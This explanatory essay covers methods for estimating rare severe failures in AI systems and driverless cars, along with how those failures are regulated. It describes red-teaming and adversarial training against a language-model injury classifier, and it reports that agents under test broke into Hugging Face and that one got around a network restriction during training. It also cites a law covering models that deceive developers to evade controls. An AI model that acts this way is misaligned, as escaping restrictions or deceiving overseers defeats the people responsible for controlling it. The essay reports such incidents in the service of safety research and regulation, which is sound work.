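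Multilevel splitting does this by dividing a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let *s* be a score for how close a drive came to a collision, with a collision at *L*ₖ, and choose easier levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on below it. Then

P(collision) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁)

Suppose a team simulates 1,000 drives and keeps the 100 that came closest to a pedestrian. It copies them, changes each copy slightly (the pedestrian steps out a little earlier, the road is a little wetter) and keeps the closest 100 of the new 1,000. If the team reaches a collision after seven rounds, each with a one-in-ten chance, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million. The team needed 7,000 simulated drives to get this estimate.

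Splitting requires a score that rises before a failure. It will detect a car that brakes a little too late on many drives, but it may miss one that accelerates whenever it sees a particular road sign, because the score may not rise beforehand. The estimate also depends on how closely the simulator matches real traffic, so a wrong assumption about how often pedestrians step into the road will distort it.

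*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to small language models. It estimated the chance that a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Older methods that search through possible input texts often found none that produced the token, and so gave an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead searched among the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, which can be changed gradually, unlike words.

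They compared their method with the strongest existing one, which tends to overestimate the rarest events. Which was better depended on the cost of each kind of mistake. One common measure gives an estimate *p* of a true probability *q* the penalty

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. When underestimates are penalized this much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. When the two errors were penalized about equally, the new method did better on the models with one and four layers, and the two methods were nearly equal on the model with two layers. The older method's tendency to overestimate may well be an advantage in a safety audit, since an overestimate wastes some effort while an underestimate may let a dangerous system into use. All of these models were tiny compared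 with those in commercial services, and a rare token is only a stand-in for a harmful answer.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A company can also forecast failures it has not yet seen. Companies test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send billions. A query that got a safe answer in a test might still get a harmful one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance of a harmful answer to each test query, which they call the elicitation probability, and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

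They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

and let *S* be the share of queries whose score exceeds a given *ψ*. For many kinds of data, extreme-value theory predicts that among the highest scores

log *S* ≈ *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds:

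| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A company that tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answer, but according to the forecast, 100,000 queries are likely to produce at least one fairly dangerous answer.

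Jones and colleagues tested requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They also found that the combined risk can be high even when every individual query is fairly safe. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

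These tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, with the same kinds of queries in both. Real users change what they ask, and the largest services are much bigger than the deployments tested. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail even when the deployment is much closer in size to the evaluation. For 11 language models, they measured the probability that the answer to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

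Their explanation is that real use may include a rare kind of input that the test lacks, in which case the line describes only the ordinary inputs. If a model's scores on common inputs barely predict its scores on rare ones, a better formula won't help, because the data doesn't contain the needed information.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to be more predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model so that the forecast from the test matches the worst scores in the deployment. In a game where a language model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training aimed directly at that risk. The method is promising for dangers that a developer can already include in the large set, but a kind of input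 missing from that set could still cause failures that the forecast misses.

Extrapolation has a clear advantage over searching for failures because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

### Adversarial training

Finding a rare failure is useful only if developers can then remove it and others like it. In adversarial training, people or programs act as adversaries by looking for inputs on which a model does especially badly, and developers then train the model on those inputs. This search can find in an hour a failure that might not appear in ordinary use for years.

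Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this in 2022 on a deliberately simple task. One language model continued short stories, and a separate classifier had to reject every continuation in which a character got hurt. An injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier failed to reject, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and the contractors then used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the examples collected so far.

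Contractors took longer to find failures in the final classifier. With the tool, they needed 26 minutes on average, compared with 13 for the original classifier. Without it, they needed 44 minutes instead of 20. But on ordinary stories, the number of failures did not fall. Of 2,447 injurious passages, the original classifier missed two, and the later ones missed two or three. These counts are too small to show even a halving of the failure rate. The low rate came mostly from a very strict threshold, at which the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages.

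Four months later, the team published a much more critical assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. It wrote that it had fallen well short of that goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher had found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%.

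The team suspected that the contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat slit the day before. Their instructions rewarded the lowest possible score from the classifier, which encouraged such cases. Training on borderline injuries did not stop the classifier from missing blatant ones. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would make it safer only against those examples.

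Later work has tried to cover more of the possible inputs. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) still describes adversarially trained language models as surprisingly brittle. It proposes using a second model to generate many new harmful prompts, then searching near each one for a worse version. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses a weakness in how such models refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but those tests don't show whether it could recover after starting a harmful answer. Its method trains models to correct themselves partway through.

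Neither approach can show that no failures remain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures before release. It cites a public competition in which participants carried out over 60,000 successful attacks on the products of seven companies. Whether an hour of testing reveals a failure depends on the testers as well as the model.

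### Arguing for safety before operation

Since no single method is enough, some developers and regulators want a safety case before a system goes into use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Because nobody can test that claim directly, the argument divides it into smaller, testable claims.

Suppose an operator wants to show that a driverless car will drive into road workers on fewer than one in 10 million freeway trips. Testing this directly would take 30 million clean trips. A safety case could instead combine three claims:

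| Claim | Highest rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets a closure that is missing from its map | 1 in 1,000 trips | Trip records |
| The car then fails to recognise the closure and enters it | 1 in 1,000 such closures | 3,000 different closures passed correctly |
| An emergency stop then fails | 1 in 10 entries | 30 successful tests |

Multiplying the rates gives one in 10 million after about 3,000 tests instead of 30 million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits from the rule of three in this way gives a more pessimistic result than the 95% confidence level suggests. This errs on the side of safety, but it can distort a comparison between two designs if the argument for one has more steps.

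The more dangerous mistake is to multiply failure rates when the failures are not independent. If a car fails to recognise the cones and its emergency stop relies on the same cameras and model, the stop will probably fail too. The stop's failure rate is then nearly 1 instead of 1 in 10, and the risk is about ten times what was claimed. Most of Waymo's June 2026 changes for closed lanes shared this weakness.

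The evidence can also be wrong. A safety case for any of Schwarzer and Niekum's 11 models would have understated the risk if it had relied on the forecast for those toxic prompts. A reviewer therefore has to ask how each claim could be false and which other claims would then fail. The main benefit of a safety case is that it records these assumptions before anyone gets hurt. It also puts the burden of proof on the operator, because the system stays off until the operator shows that it is safe enough. California's freeway ban on Waymo had the same effect. After a routine fault, by contrast, a system usually keeps running unless someone shows that it is too dangerous.

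### Stopping first

Developers sometimes stop work before they have diagnosed a failure or made a safety case. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In July, agents it was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it stopped a much wider range of work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the September pause to an agent that got around a network restriction during training, although the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

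Pausing a system over a routine fault would be an overreaction. When Anthropic's servers dropped the most likely token, the company corrected the software while Claude kept running. Dangerous failures are handled differently because one more could do much more harm. As with reviewing an agent's actions, a week's pause is worthwhile if the chance *p* of a severe failure in that week, multiplied by its harm *H*, exceeds the losses from pausing.

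One incident in 50 weeks is compatible with a *p* anywhere from 0.05% to 11% a week, so the decision depends mainly on *H*. If *H* is large enough, even the lowest plausible *p* justifies a pause.

A broad pause also works without a list of every hazard. Halting all freeway trips, for example, protected closures that Waymo did not know about. But a pause does not fix the underlying fault, and OpenAI had to stop again about a month after it announced the first pause. Both pauses were voluntary, so OpenAI decided for itself how confident it had to be before it resumed.

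### What the law treats separately

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for routine monitoring and serious incidents. A company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. This duty is the legal equivalent of the repair loop. The company must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

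California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, focuses on severe failures. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 |
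|---|---|---|---|
| Routine faults | Continuous monitoring under a written plan | No equivalent monitoring plan, but a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | No general duty |
| Normal deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | Without undue delay | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure | – | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
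| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

An amendment of July 2026 postponed the dates for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier of the two new dates covers uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law, so it would not have governed Waymo's faults directly.

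Under the EU rules, a provider must investigate a serious incident, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A quick rollback, which was often the right response in the routine cases, could destroy evidence after a death. A provider can reduce this risk by saving a complete copy of the faulty version before it changes anything.

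Rules that require a report only after harm do not cover dangerous failures that have not yet hurt anyone. Waymo attributed no collisions to the school-bus fault, so driving past children leaving a bus would probably not count as a serious incident under a definition like the EU's. The American recall procedure is better suited to such cases, because a manufacturer must report a safety defect whether or not it has injured anyone. SB 53 also requires one kind of report without an injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to cause it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. For most other failures of AI models, both the EU law and SB 53 require a report only after harm has occurred, when a good early warning could have prevented it.

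### Whether small faults predict large ones

If minor faults reliably predicted severe ones, much of this extra effort would be unnecessary. An operator could count the small failures, reduce them and expect the large ones to decline as well. The idea goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and studied more than 75,000 accident reports. In 1931 he concluded that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Frank Bird found a similar pattern in 1966 in 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies, though with different numbers. Later data varied even more:

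| Data | For each | There were |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Major injury | 29 minor injuries, 300 accidents without injury |
| Bird, 1966 | Serious injury | 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damage, 600 near misses |
| Confined spaces, 1991 | Serious injury or death | 1.2 minor injuries |
| British workplaces, mid-1990s | Death | 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries with at least three days off work, 2,754 minor injuries |

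The rows use different categories, so they are not strictly comparable, but a ratio that is 29 in one place and about 1 in another is of little use for prediction. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his files are lost. Near misses often go unreported, which affects any count of them.

A more serious objection is that a ratio does not show the effect of reducing minor accidents. Anderson and Denkl (2010), in *The Heinrich Accident Triangle*, studied the oil and gas industry, where minor accidents had fallen considerably but deaths had stopped falling for five to eight years. They attributed this to companies focusing on minor accidents at the expense of rarer, more serious risks.

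The reason is easiest to see by separating the causes. If cause *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times a year and each occurrence has a probability *s*ᵢ of serious harm, the expected number of serious accidents is

*f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + …

Suppose a factory robot drops 1,000 parts a year, and each drop has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone. Twice a year it also swings into an area where people walk, with a one-in-20 chance of serious injury each time. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101 a year. If engineers halve the number of dropped parts, total incidents fall by about half but expected serious injuries fall by only 0.5%. If they halve the swings instead, expected serious injuries fall by about half, although the number of incidents hardly changes.

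Small failures are good evidence about large ones when both have the same cause and only the circumstances made the small ones harmless. A Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus while no child is in the road has made the same mistake as one that hits a child while passing. Entering a closed lane that happens to be empty is informative for the same reason.

The same distinction helps explain the results with language models. Jones and colleagues' forecast is a more careful version of Heinrich's idea, and it also assumes that the worst cases continue a pattern visible in milder ones. The forecast worked fairly well when the dangerous queries resembled the tested ones and failed when they may have been of a different kind. Redwood's classifier also shows the risk of relying on minor cases, because it still missed blatant injuries after being trained on borderline ones.

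Harmless faults can also combine. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that in complex, tightly connected systems, major accidents often begin with trivial events that interact in ways nobody foresaw. The mistaken prediction behind the school-bus fault was one such trivial event. An operator would have ranked it near the bottom of a list of minor faults sorted by frequency, but much higher after asking what each fault could have caused with a child in the road or with another function relying on the wrong value.
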